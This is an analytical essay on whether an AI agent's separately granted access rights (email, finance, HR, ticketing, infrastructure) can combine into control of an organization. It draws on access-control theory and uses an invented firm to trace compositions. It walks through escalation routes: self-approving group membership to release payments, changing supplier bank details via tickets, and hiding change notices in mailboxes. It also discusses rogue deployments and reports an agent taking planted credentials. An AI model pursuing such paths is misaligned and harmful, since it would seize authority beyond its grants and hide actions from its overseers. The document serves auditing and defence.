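# Can an AI agent's separate access rights add up to control of an organization?

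## The grants, the agent and the claim

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what in a computer system. A typical company has separate systems for email, accounts and payments, personnel records, and help requests, as well as the servers and networks beneath them. An employee normally has access to only the few that the job requires. Companies have recently begun to give the same kind of access to AI agents, programs in which a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) chooses actions and carries them out through other software. An agent that sorts mail needs access to the mailbox, and one that enters invoices needs access to the accounting system. An agent that does both jobs and then takes on a third and a fourth ends up with a range of access that almost no employee has. Whether that access could ever amount to control of the whole organization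 depends partly on the computer systems and partly on the company, the law and the people who work there.

### Accounts, permissions and roles

An account is a system's entry for someone who may use it, together with a credential to prove that whoever signs in is the owner. A person's credential may be a password, while software more often uses a token (a long secret string). After signing in, the account holder can do only what their permissions allow. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines a permission as an approval to perform an operation on one or more protected objects. Permission to read a salary record is therefore separate from permission to change it. The paper defines a role as a job function with the authority that goes with it, so an administrator can move a clerk from purchasing to sales by swapping one role for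 another instead of editing dozens of permissions. For simplicity, the paper restricts "user" to human beings, but it notes that the term could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents".

A grant is a policy decision that confers one or more permissions, as in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026). A function-scoped grant confers permissions within a single business function. For example, an HR grant might allow access to personnel records but not to the bank account.

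Reading copies information out without changing the system. Because the reader keeps that information, Parkinson and colleagues propose treating an agent as marked by everything it has had the right to read during a session, even after that right has lapsed. Writing changes the entries. Approval power lets its holder release or enable someone else's action without performing it, as when a manager signs off a purchase that a clerk has requested. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) draws attention to agents that cannot open sensitive data but can approve another party's access to them. An auditor who listed only the files such an agent can open would miss this authority.

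### How one agent comes to hold several grants

The simplest way to give an agent access is to give it its own identity. Microsoft, whose Entra service manages accounts for many companies, offers a user account for agents that work as "long-term digital employees", with a mailbox, chat access and a place in HR systems. The account has no password, and administrators cannot give it privileged administrator roles, but they can add it to groups, and it inherits their permissions. Microsoft describes this kind of access as "persistent, accumulative", since any colleague can share a file with the agent or forward it an email.

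An agent can instead borrow an employee's access and act on that person's behalf. In an example from Microsoft, an agent that schedules meetings for Alice can manage only Alice's calendar. How much an agent can do this way depends on the employee's own access and on the token that passes it to the agent. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store their work in repositories. If the programmer gives it an older type of token with broad scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the programmer can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two tools, both read-only.

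A company may also split the work among several linked agents. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes how this should work. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to execute it, and only the banking agent has authority over money. The article says that in practice such limits tend to fail. For example, an analyst's assistant with access to customer transactions asks a second agent for a summary, and the second agent then works on records that no policy allowed it to use. The writer is developing a protocol meant to fix this, so has some interest in the diagnosis, but the mechanism is simple enough to accept on its merits. If one agent can get the others to do what it asks, their separate access rights can work as if that one agent held them all.

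### An invented company

Take Larkfield, an imaginary maker of laboratory pumps with 400 employees. Over nine months the heads of five departments each ask for help from the company's AI agent, and each signs off one function-scoped grant. The agent has its own identity and works through the day without a person confirming each step. These are its permissions:

| Function | May read | May write | May approve | May not do |
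|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | All staff mailboxes and calendars | Sort and file messages; send from its own address and from the shared accounts, HR and IT-help addresses | Release of messages held by the spam filter | Send under an employee's name |
| Finance | Ledger, invoices, supplier records, bank balances | Enter invoices; draft payments; change supplier details if an approved ticket says so | Nothing | Release a payment to the bank |
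| HR | Personnel records | Create records for new staff; change job title, department or line manager | Nothing | Change pay; dismiss anyone |
| Ticketing | All requests from staff | Open, assign and close requests | Routine requests on a fixed list: software licences, shared folders, supplier-detail changes, standard server changes | Approve anything off the list |
| Infrastructure | Server settings and logs | Restart services; install updates; make server changes that carry an approved ticket | Nothing | Create administrator accounts; delete backups |

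Each grant in the table has a sensible purpose and limit. The finance grant doesn't let the agent move money, and the infrastructure grant doesn't cover the backups. Nobody at Larkfield has approved the table as a whole, because nobody was asked to.

In July 2026 Microsoft described an arrangement much like this one, in which one agent can get into a company's mail, file store, help requests and code. Microsoft wrote that each connection may seem harmless when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent match up data from different systems and do things that nobody approved in combination. It said combined access "may result in broader effective permissions than evaluated individually". Microsoft offered this as advice to customers and reported no incident or measurement. It sells the identity tools it recommends as the remedy, but it also sells agents, so it has little reason to invent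 the problem.

Microsoft, a cautious supplier, currently blocks agents in Entra from roles such as Global Administrator and User Administrator, and from any permission that gives full control of all user accounts. It allows roles including Exchange Administrator (Exchange is its email system), Billing Administrator and Network Administrator. The rules therefore prevent a company from making an agent an administrator of everyone's accounts, which would be the most direct way to give it power over the company's systems. However, the published list restricts roles individually, and Larkfield's agent, as described, needs neither Global Administrator nor User Administrator.

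### Why access matters to takeover

In AI safety, a takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over human institutions against the will of the people in them. An agent that already holds access grants in an organization can attempt a takeover without first breaking in. An AI system outside the organization would have to steal a credential or exploit a software flaw, and defenders have decades of practice at stopping both.

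Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, bases his threat model on this observation. He assumes that the agent means no harm and that every underlying system works as designed, and he attributes the danger to authority that the agent inherits from its surroundings. In a small experiment, he gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and left secret credentials where it could access them. Without safeguards, the agent accessed them in all ten runs. Goel designed the set-up to elicit this behavior, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary deployments, but no run required a software vulnerability.

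The research organization METR studied a related danger, the "rogue deployment", in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A rogue deployment is a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents it studied plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust, and it expected robustness to rise substantially within months. A rogue deployment has to hide its existence, but Larkfield's agent does not, because the company installed it and wants it running. If the agent were misaligned, meaning that it pursued ends its operators did not intend and would reject, it would have to hide only the purpose of some of its actions.

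That is the worry at its most general. To test it, one has to break it into claims that could each turn out false:

1. Organizations give a single AI agent, or a group of linked agents, function-scoped grants in several business functions at once.
2. The permissions in those grants combine into powers that nobody granted, which an analyst can find by following every available combination until nothing new turns up.
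3. The combined powers reach the systems that run the organization.
4. Reaching those systems amounts to organization-wide control, in the sense of setting what the organization does and keeping that power when its people object.
5. An agent in this position would be able to put the powers together and disposed to do so.

If all five premises hold, an agent's separate access rights can add up to control of an organization. The first premise is a matter of counting, and the second and third are matters of engineering. The fourth depends on what control is and on how the law and colleagues would treat a machine that claimed it. The fifth concerns the behaviour of AI models. Someone could readily accept the first three and still think the fourth absurd.

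### How common such agents are

Suppliers sell the arrangement that the first premise describes. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform that, Fortune (2026) reported, can connect databases, customer and HR systems, ticketing tools and other internal applications, and let agents run processes across them. Each agent gets a defined identity and explicit permissions, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026). OpenAI presents the breadth of these connections as the point of the product, since its "AI coworkers" are meant to have the shared business context that an effective employee has. The launch shows that companies can buy such a system, but not how many have bought it or how broadly they have set the permissions.

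The best first-hand evidence on use is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. It covers 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, all built on the Model Context Protocol, the leading standard for connecting agents to other software. It sorts the tools into those that read data, analyse data or act on the outside world. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%. Among the high-stakes action tools with worldwide use, the most popular package can send email and manage permissions in a company's Google Workspace.

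Other figures in the same study count against the premise. Software-related tools make up 67% of the total and 90% of downloads, while office and administrative work accounts for about 1% of downloads. 84% of the packages contain tools from only one domain of work. Most grants therefore cover one function, and they are combined when somebody connects several packages to one agent, which Stein did not measure. He used downloads as a proxy for use, but they probably reflect what developers try out more than what companies run every day. The download counts also leave out many of the ready-made connectors that an ordinary office would choose.

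Surveys also show low agent use within individual business functions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a 2026 survey that put agent use at 9% in service operations, 7% in human resources and 5% in strategy and corporate finance. On those figures, at most 5% of respondents could have had agents in both HR and corporate finance, and fewer still would have had the same agent in both, so Larkfield is unusual.

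Suppliers' own surveys report more agent activity, and they deserve more suspicion. SailPoint, which sells identity-security software, found in 2025 that 82% of organizations already used AI agents and that 39% had seen agents get into systems they were not authorized to use, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise*. SailPoint stands to gain from high figures on both. In a 2026 survey by the file-storage company Box, 79% of respondents thought it important or critical that agents connect directly to systems and data sources, but only 34% had formal standards for how agents access company data, according to Box's *Agentic AI is here*. The 79% measures what respondents want. Salesforce, which sells both business software and agents, reported that 54% of organizations had a centralized framework for overseeing their agents. If that is roughly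 right, almost half of organizations have no office responsible for adding up the access rights each agent holds.

None of these figures counts agents with grants in five functions at once, so the premise can't rest on a count. It seems safe as a claim about what companies can do today with products on the market, but looks false for 2026 as a claim about what most companies do, above all in finance and HR. The argument needs only the weaker claim, because one organization with an agent like Larkfield's would be enough to ask what its grants add up to. Estimating how much of the economy is exposed requires the stronger claim, and there the growth of agents' access matters more than its current level. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a read-only role, the work expands to fixing what the agent finds, and the team grants broader access than it intended and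 moves on.

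## When permissions combine into new ones

The second premise is that separate permissions combine into powers that nobody granted, and that an analyst can find those powers. The first claim is easy to illustrate. A well-known impossibility result challenges the second, but it matters less for a real company than its wording suggests.

Composition means using several permissions together to bring about a result that none of them allows alone. The exact test is that the holder can bring about the result by using all the permissions in the set, but cannot after losing any one of them. The second condition excludes permissions that contribute nothing. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on privacy, applies much the same test to harm. Each step must be lawful in itself, and removing any one step would have kept the personal information from reaching the point where it hurt someone. On this definition,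 a reviewer who examines a single step and finds nothing wrong with it is correct.

Combining permissions is also ordinary. An agent that reads a help request, looks up the order and sends a reply has combined three permissions, and companies buy agents to do this. Only some combinations cause problems. In Goel's example, an agent reads a file, processes the contents and writes the output. No single tool call is unsafe, but anyone who controls the input file can use the agent to write files of their own choosing.

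### Three kinds of composition

The most familiar kind of combination is joining information from several sources. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), one agent questions several others, and each truthfully gives a piece of information that seems harmless on its own, such as a location, a role assignment or a table matching ID numbers to people. Together the answers can reveal someone's identity or state of health. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this composition and distinguishes it from inference, in which a single answer is enough to deduce a hidden fact. It identifies composition as the outcome that controls on individual steps address least. Larkfield's agent can already read the calendars, the ledger and the personnel records, so it wouldn't need to question anyone. It could work out, before the purchasing staff know, that the company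 is about to drop a supplier.

An agent can also complete a procedure whose steps the company assigned to different people. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank where a case handler wants to compensate a client. If the handler has no access to payments, the bank's system cannot pay the client at all. If the handler has direct access, the handler can pay alone. In a third design, the handler can only request a payment and a separate reviewer can only approve it. The two then form a minimal sufficient coalition, a group that can bring about the outcome but could not do so without every member. If the bank gave one agent the rights both to request and to approve payments, the procedure would still have two steps on paper, but the agent could carry out both.

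The remaining kind of composition changes who holds which permission. An agent might add an account to a group, approve a request for access, or give another agent a task along with a credential. The handover can happen without any administrator noticing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that passes on a shortened version of part of a user's task. The second agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool accepts the credential as genuine, although the action is no longer clearly connected to what the user authorized. According to the paper, agent systems often have no explicit step that narrows authority when one agent passes it to another.

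Combinations that yield a new permission matter most because the new permission can then be combined with the others. Someone with five permissions has 26 possible sets of two or more. Most of those sets do nothing interesting, and if none yields a new permission, an auditor who has checked all 26 has finished. If one yields a sixth permission, the number of sets rises to 57, and one of the new sets may yield a seventh. Other combinations, such as joining information or completing a payment procedure, usually leave the permissions unchanged.

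The boundaries are not sharp. A password in a forwarded email is information until somebody signs in with it. An agent that completes the procedure for granting access also changes permissions. An auditor therefore has to look at what each combination produces as well as the permissions that go into it.

### Why no program can check every system

In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) noted the many stories of attackers breaking supposedly secure systems within hours. They blamed the lack of proof that such systems were secure. The basic operations of a protection system look simple, they wrote, but can interact in extremely complex ways that informal arguments overlook.

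In the same year, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formalized the problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represent a system's permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject (a user or a running program), and each column to an object, such as a file or another subject. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject holds over the column's object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

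Their example has two subjects, Sam and Joe, who start with no rights. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and the system makes him the owner of both. Owners may grant rights to others, so Sam lets Joe run Code and read Data. Joe now has two rights, and nobody has broken a rule.

A command leaks a right when it enters that right in a cell that did not contain it. The leak counts even if the same command immediately deletes the right, because a moment is long enough to copy a file. A starting table is unsafe for a given right if some sequence of commands ends in a leak of that right. By this definition, almost every useful system is unsafe, since Sam can always give away access to his own files. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing Sam and anyone he trusts from the table before testing whether anyone else could cause a leak. If an auditor checking a company's AI agent counts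 the agent among the trusted parties, the test will leave out the agent it was meant to check.

The main theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every starting table, whether a right can leak. Harrison and colleagues prove this by using permissions to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Each subject represents one cell, and a right it holds over itself represents the symbol in that cell. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Commands imitate the machine's moves, creating a new subject whenever the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could detect every leak could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine will reach its final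 state, which no algorithm can do. Applying the same construction to a universal machine, which can run any other machine's program, yields a single fixed system for which no algorithm gives the right answer on every starting table.

Restricting the system only partly solves the problem. If every command performs only one basic operation, an algorithm can answer the question, but Harrison and colleagues concede that such systems are not very realistic. If nobody can create new subjects or objects, an algorithm can also answer it, but probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, recounts a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo that the problem stays undecidable even in systems that never delete anything and whose commands check at most two conditions. If the commands in such systems check only one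 condition each, the problem becomes decidable. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in the treatment of single-operation systems, but neither affects the main theorem.

Larkfield can still study its own permissions. The theorem rules out a single program that gives a correct verdict on every possible system, but Larkfield has only one system, or a few connected ones. Harrison and colleagues wrote that people who verify operating systems would have to work on restricted or individual cases, and had doubtless realized this already. A buyer should still be skeptical of any supplier who claims that its scanner finds every path to extra access, in any customer's systems, without false alarms.

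Listing the commands that leak a right proves that it can leak, but proving that it can't leak requires ruling out every sequence of commands. Even for single-operation systems, Harrison and colleagues thought that probably no method could guarantee a short proof. A company that searches for a week without finding a dangerous chain therefore has little evidence that none exists.

### What the take-grant model gains and gives up

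The take-grant model gets a quick answer by fixing the rules in advance. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, presents it as a response to the undecidability result. Subjects and objects become points in a graph, and an arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first holds over the second. Four rules can change the graph:

- A subject with the *take* right over a point can copy to itself any right that the point holds.
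- A subject with the *grant* right over a point can give that point any right that the subject holds.
- A subject can create a new point and hold any rights over it.
- A subject can remove rights that it holds.

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that under rules like these, testing whether a right can reach a given holder takes time proportional to the number of points and arrows in the graph. As Bishop points out, this remains true even though subjects may create new points without limit, the ability that the 1976 proof used to imitate an unlimited tape.

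The speed comes from a surprising property of the rules, which let rights travel against an arrow as well as along it. In an example from Snyder, *a* holds the grant right over *c*, and *c* holds the grant right over *b*. *a* cannot copy *c*'s right over *b* directly because it has no take right over *c*. Instead, *a* creates a new object *d*, over which it holds both take and grant, and gives *c* the grant right over *d*. Then *c* grants *d* its right over *b*, and *a* takes that right from *d*.

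If the subjects cooperate, the direction of the take and grant rights between them does not matter. A group of subjects joined by these rights is called an island, and each member can get any right that another member holds. Most of the test consists of finding the islands and the paths through passive objects that connect them.

Five employees might not all cooperate. Snyder allows for this by counting the smallest number of subjects who must act for a transfer to succeed, which he calls the conspiracy. He also defines theft as a transfer in which no original owner grants the right away, although an owner may still help by accident. When one agent holds all the grants, a conspiracy is much easier to organize because the agent doesn't have to persuade several people to cooperate.

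Bishop adds separate rules for information. If one subject can write to a mailbox and another can read it, information can pass between them without changing anyone's rights. This separates two of the kinds of composition described above, since someone can learn a document's contents without gaining the right to open the file. Bishop also calls a model safe if no right or piece of information can reach a holder who shouldn't have it, and a real system secure only if it correctly implements a safe model.

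The model's speed is useful to a company only if the company's systems follow the model's rules, and Larkfield's don't obviously follow them. The agent can change a supplier's details only if the change is in an approved ticket, and none of the four rules includes a condition like that. Larkfield would have to translate its software into take-grant terms, and each simplification could omit a real path or add a false one. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, applied the model to an existing computer system and found security weaknesses and ways to fix them. It concluded that the model can be used this way with the proper extensions, and it proposed three.

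### Following the combinations to the end

An analyst can avoid much of this by writing rules for the company at hand. The analyst first lists everything the holder can do, then writes rules of the form "whoever can do these things can also come to do that". The analyst applies every rule whose conditions the current list meets, adds the results to the list, and repeats until a full round adds nothing. The final list, called the closure, contains everything the holder can end up able to do. In symbols, S₀ is the starting list, Sₖ₊₁ is Sₖ plus every ability whose conditions all lie in Sₖ, and the closure is the first Sₖ for which Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ.

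The procedure always stops if the number of possible abilities is finite and the rules only add to the list. With 50 possible abilities, at most 50 rounds can add anything. The order in which the analyst applies the rules does not affect the final list. The procedure avoids undecidability because it does not model the unlimited creation of new subjects. It lists "a newly created account" as one entry, however many accounts the holder could open.

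A small case shows it at work. Consider a firm in which one agent holds four permissions. It may request a new supplier, request membership of a staff group, approve routine requests of both sorts, and enter invoices from listed suppliers. The firm lets members of its Payments group release payments to the bank. The agent does not belong to that group, and nobody has given it any right to release money. Four rules describe the firm:

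1. Requesting a supplier and approving the request puts a supplier of the agent's choice on the list.
2. Requesting membership of the Payments group and approving the request gives the agent the right to release payments.
3. With its chosen supplier on the list and the right to enter invoices, the agent can create a payment that waits for release.
4. With a waiting payment and the right to release payments, the agent can send the money.

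| Round | What the agent gains | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier of its choice on the list; the right to release payments | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | A payment to that supplier, waiting for release | 3 |
| 3 | Money sent to that supplier | 4 |
| 4 | Nothing, so the procedure stops | None |

The agent started with permissions that a junior clerk might have, but the closure includes sending the firm's money to a supplier the agent chooses. All four permissions are necessary for that result. Without the right to request group membership, the agent can set up a payment but needs someone else to complete it. If it can't approve requests, the first round adds nothing to what it could do at the start. The firm should take away the approval right, even though it looked like the most routine of the four.

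Permissions can combine into powers that nobody granted, and an analyst can find those powers if the list of rules is complete. In practice, an incomplete list is the most likely reason for the procedure to fail. Chen and colleagues found an example in OpenCode, an agent for programmers. Its Plan setting restricts ordinary file editing but still lets the agent run shell commands, which can edit files just as well. Of the 599 outcomes the researchers tested, the agent could bring about the same 537 under Plan as under the less restricted Build setting. An analyst who treated the editing restriction as a real barrier would have computed too small a closure.

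The procedure can also overstate what an agent could do, because it ignores time, detection and the chance that someone withdraws a permission partway through. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) uses a closure of this kind in a proposal to let an agent's authority rise, up to a fixed ceiling, as evidence of its reliability accumulates. The paper describes its closure as an over-approximation of the permissions that might become active, not the exact set of effects an agent could achieve. It also warns that the evidence requirement stops working as a security control if the agent can manufacture the evidence, a warning that applies well beyond this scheme.

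### Measuring reach across the organization chart

Writing rules for every system in a large company is slow. Christophe Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, published in July 2026, offers a quicker way to decide where to look. The traditional principle of least privilege gives each account only the permissions its job requires. Parisel argues that this is not enough for agents and proposes least autonomy, which also counts what an agent might bring about through other agents it can influence.

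He draws the company as a tree. In his example, the root divides into Operations and Corporate. Operations contains Finance, Engineering and Compliance, and Corporate contains Legal. Smaller units sit below these, with individual resources such as wire transfers or audit evidence at the bottom.

The distance between two permissions depends first on where their resources are in the tree. This structural part of the distance is 1/2^(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both resources, counting the root as zero. Resources in Operations and Corporate share only the root, so D is 0 and the structural part is 1/2. For resources in Finance and Engineering, the lowest shared unit is Operations, so D is 1 and the structural part is 1/8. Each further level divides the figure by four, which gives 1/32 for resources in two separate units within Finance.

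Parisel then multiplies the distance by a sensitivity factor between 1.00 and 2.00, using the higher of the two resources' factors. A resource's factor rises with the damage that a loss of confidentiality or integrity would do, and it is higher for direct access than for approval power. Position in the company always outweighs sensitivity, because each level of the tree changes the distance fourfold and sensitivity can at most double it.

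The pairs of permissions that decide Parisel's main results have a factor of 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 across Finance and Engineering and 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875 across Operations and Corporate. Parisel sets a budget of 0.5, the greatest distance allowed between any two permissions that one agent holds or can reach through others. One agent in the example can write audit evidence in Compliance and read legal holds in Legal. These two permissions are 0.875 apart, so the agent exceeds the budget even though it has no contact with any other agent.

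These figures depend heavily on the organization chart. Inside Operations, no distance can exceed 2.00 × 1/8 = 0.25, so an agent could hold every permission in Finance, Engineering and Compliance and still pass. Between Operations and Corporate, the smallest possible distance is exactly 0.5, so any pair with a sensitivity factor above 1.00 fails. In this example, the budget effectively bans holding permissions on both sides of the top division when either one is sensitive. If the company moved Compliance to Corporate, different agents would fail, although none of them could do anything new.

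The budget covers the reach of one agent. To cover the relations between agents, Parisel builds an influence graph, which has an arrow from agent U to agent V when two conditions hold. First, U can write to something V reads, as in Bishop's mailbox, or the two can exchange messages. Second, the greatest distance between their relevant permissions reaches a threshold that the company chooses. For agents that share a resource, the relevant permissions are the things U can write and the things V can read. Parisel sets the threshold at 0.21875, the distance between Finance and Engineering. He then treats each agent as having the permissions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

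Two tests on this graph check for dangerous pairs of agents. Authorization composition occurs when agent U has approval power over something agent V can access, and U can also influence V. In the example, U handles wire transfers and writes to a queue that authorizes software signing. V reads that queue and has access to the release manifest, which the queue's approvals unlock. U can therefore unlock the manifest and also influence the agent that has access to it.

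Decision manipulation occurs when the influence runs the other way, from the agent that needs an approval to the agent that gives it. In Parisel's example, the requesting agent writes to the review evidence that the approving agent reads, so it can influence the decision on its own request. Each of the four agents in these two pairs has a reach of 0.21875, well within the budget of 0.5, but both pairs still fail. A further test, which Parisel switches off in the example, detects influence that connects areas the company has said must stay separate.

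Both tests require two distinct agents, so neither can be applied to a company like Larkfield, which has put everything into one. If a single agent holds an approval power together with the access it unlocks, Parisel reports a separation-of-duties concern, but he leaves this outside his formal definition of least autonomy. The supplier case shows how a combination of permissions can go undetected. If the firm keeps all four permissions within Finance, no distance between them can exceed 2.00 × 1/32 = 0.0625, so the agent stays well within the budget, and the pair tests don't apply. Parisel leaves interactions at such short distances to ordinary access controls, which is reasonable if the company has them.

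These arrows flag possible paths, which may not be feasible. V may be able to read a queue but never act on what U writes there. Longer paths are even weaker evidence, because if U influences V through one resource and V influences W through another, anything U writes may still have no way to reach W. By contrast, older tools called attack graphs, which trace an intruder's route through a network, attach explicit preconditions to every step. Parisel acknowledges that an arrow is not "evidence of direct data flow, provenance, command authority, or realized execution". He describes the measure as a conservative screen, meaning that a positive result calls for a review but proves nothing by itself.

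Calling Parisel's screen "conservative" is a little generous. A conservative screen may raise false alarms but should miss nothing, and Parisel acknowledges that his model may underestimate risk as well as overestimate it, because it ignores time, the state of a workflow and conditional approvals. He tested it only on an invented company and leaves the accuracy of its warnings to future work. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, shares Parisel's diagnosis but prefers to keep ordinary permission checks and add a veto over the task as a whole, with a record of every change in the agent's authority. Parisel's measure still seems useful for deciding which of several hundred agents to examine first. Checking whether a flagged path works requires writing down the rules of the actual systems, including their conditions, and computing the closure.

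## How email, finance, HR, ticketing and infrastructure depend on one another

The third premise is that an agent's combined powers reach the systems that run the organization. Whether they do depends on how much each system accepts from the others without checking. Payment software, for instance, looks up a supplier's bank account in a list without checking whether the supplier is real, so anyone who can edit the list has some influence over where the money goes. The supplier list is a system of record, meaning that other systems accept its entries as true. The HR database is the system of record for who works at the company. A manager who approves an agent's access to edit one department's records may not know which other departments' software relies on them.

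In its advice on agents, Microsoft tells companies to make every connected system recheck claims, roles and scope on each call, because security is weakest where a system relies on an earlier one to have done so. This works for access rights, but facts are harder to check. Finance software can verify that a ticket carries an approval but can't determine whether the request in it was truthful.

### What each system accepts from the others

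Much other software depends on what reaches a mailbox, so an agent with email access can affect more than correspondence. When somebody edits a record, many systems email the person it concerns and rely on that person to complain if the edit is wrong. This safeguard works only if the person sees the message. Many services also let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so access to the mailbox serves as proof of identity.

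An incident at Meta in 2026 suggests how much can depend on an email address. People locked out of their Instagram accounts could ask Meta's AI-assisted support tool for a reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a bug in a separate piece of code stopped the system from checking whether the address they gave matched the one on the account. Strangers who gave their own address received the link. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May.

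Meta maintains that the tool worked as intended. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* (2026) relays a less forgiving description of it as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that has more rights than the person asking and uses them on that person's behalf. Meta also says that a stranger could sign in only where the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), while The Decoder reports that the method bypassed it entirely. These were customers' accounts, not Meta's internal systems, but office software often uses the same kind of reset.

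People also act on email, and this costs companies far more. The Record's *'Payroll pirate' hackers diverting salary payments from university employees, Microsoft says* cites an FBI figure of more than $2 billion in losses for 2024 from business email compromise, in which criminals take over an email account or conversation and trick staff into sending them money. An employee at a leading supplier of carbon products made several wire transfers to criminals, costing the company about $60 million. The finance software had no reason to block the transfers because an authorized employee made them.

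The HR system's influence is harder to see, and an HR department probably regards its entries as paperwork. At Larkfield, as at many companies, software copies those entries each night into the identity system, the directory of accounts and groups that connects many of the paths between systems. A new employee's entry creates an account. When someone moves from sales to purchasing, the update replaces one set of group memberships with another. HR entries also record who reports to whom, and the ticket system uses them to route requests to the right manager.

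IT staff maintain the Larkfield agent's own account by hand, and the account has no entry in the HR system, although Microsoft's design for agent accounts allows for one. With an HR entry, the agent could have changed its own department and gained the permissions of the new department's group, including some that its grants withhold. The "may not do" column in Larkfield's table lists only permissions that the agent lacks today, and another system may be able to supply them.

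A ticket records a request and sometimes another person's approval, which other systems treat as permission to act. At Larkfield, changes to supplier details and server settings require an approved ticket. Tickets also contain whatever people paste into them while trying to get a problem fixed, sometimes including passwords.

Finance payments depend on invoices received by email, supplier changes submitted as tickets and a staff list from HR, while hardly any other software takes instructions from the ledger. A clerk checks each payment against an invoice before releasing it, but takes the account number from the supplier record. Finance access is therefore dangerous mainly because an agent can use its access to other systems to influence payments. It gives the agent little control over those other systems.

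Email, finance, HR and ticketing all run on infrastructure. Someone with unlimited power over a server can alter the data on it, whatever limits the HR or finance software puts on its users. Larkfield's agent has much less power than that. Infrastructure also includes the logs people use to find out what happened and the backups they use to restore lost or damaged data. Both are much less useful if whoever did the damage could also change them.

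### The ten pairs

The five functions form ten pairs. For each pair, the table below lists what Larkfield's agent could do if it held only those two grants, but could not do with either alone. The entries depend on a few more details about Larkfield, which are invented but ordinary. Server alarms go to the engineers' phones instead of their mailboxes. Nobody receives wages until a payroll manager has set their salary. New employees collect their first password in person, and resetting a password requires access to both the employee's phone and their mailbox.

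| Pair | What one accepts from the other | What holding both adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and finance | Accounts staff receive invoices and queries by email | Entering an invoice and filing away questions about it | New power |
| Email and HR | The HR system emails employees when their records change | Changing a record without the employee seeing the notice | New power |
| Email and ticketing | Messages to IT help become tickets, and decisions go out by email | Approving a request without the people affected seeing the decision | New power |
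| Email and infrastructure | Very little, since alarms go by phone | Comparing messages with server logs | Information |
| Finance and HR | Payroll pays the staff whom HR lists | Comparing people's jobs and departments with spending | Information |
| Finance and ticketing | Finance accepts supplier changes that carry an approved ticket | Changing a supplier's bank details | New power |
| Finance and infrastructure | The ledger runs on the servers | Nothing beyond what each grant already allows | Nothing |
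| HR and ticketing | The ticket system looks up each person's line manager in HR | Choosing which manager decides a request | New power |
| HR and infrastructure | Servers admit accounts that come from HR entries | Putting names and jobs to the accounts in the logs | Information |
| Ticketing and infrastructure | Server tools accept changes that carry an approved ticket | Making standard server changes of the agent's choosing | New power |

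Of the ten pairs of systems, six give the agent a new power, three give it only information and one gives it nothing. The new powers vary widely in usefulness. Adding email to finance, HR or ticketing lets the agent keep people from finding out about a change, which is of little use until it can make a change worth hiding. All four pairs that include ticketing give a new power, because the other systems check tickets for permission.

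Several of these results would change if a single detail were different. If server alarms went by email, that pair would also allow concealment. Finance and HR together give an agent only information, because the payroll manager has to act before a new employee is paid. If the software paid every new employee a standard starting wage, an agent with both grants could put an invented person on the payroll. An auditor would need to ask each department what its software does with the other departments' entries, because the names of the grants don't show this.

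### Payroll thefts at American universities

In October 2025 Microsoft described thefts that relied on the link between email and HR. In the first half of that year, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-2657 took over the accounts of employees at US universities. The universities used Workday, an online HR service where employees can choose which bank account receives their salary. A single sign-in opened both an employee's mailbox and their Workday profile. The thieves replaced the bank account in the profile with their own so that the employee's salary would go to them.

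Workday emails employees when their payment details change, but the thieves had set up the mailboxes to delete or hide those warnings. If they had only had access to the HR profile, they could still have made the change, but the employee could have noticed and reversed it before any money moved. Access to the mailbox alone would have let them read the employee's email but not change the payment details. Microsoft found no flaw in Workday. The thieves combined what the two systems normally allow a signed-in employee to do.

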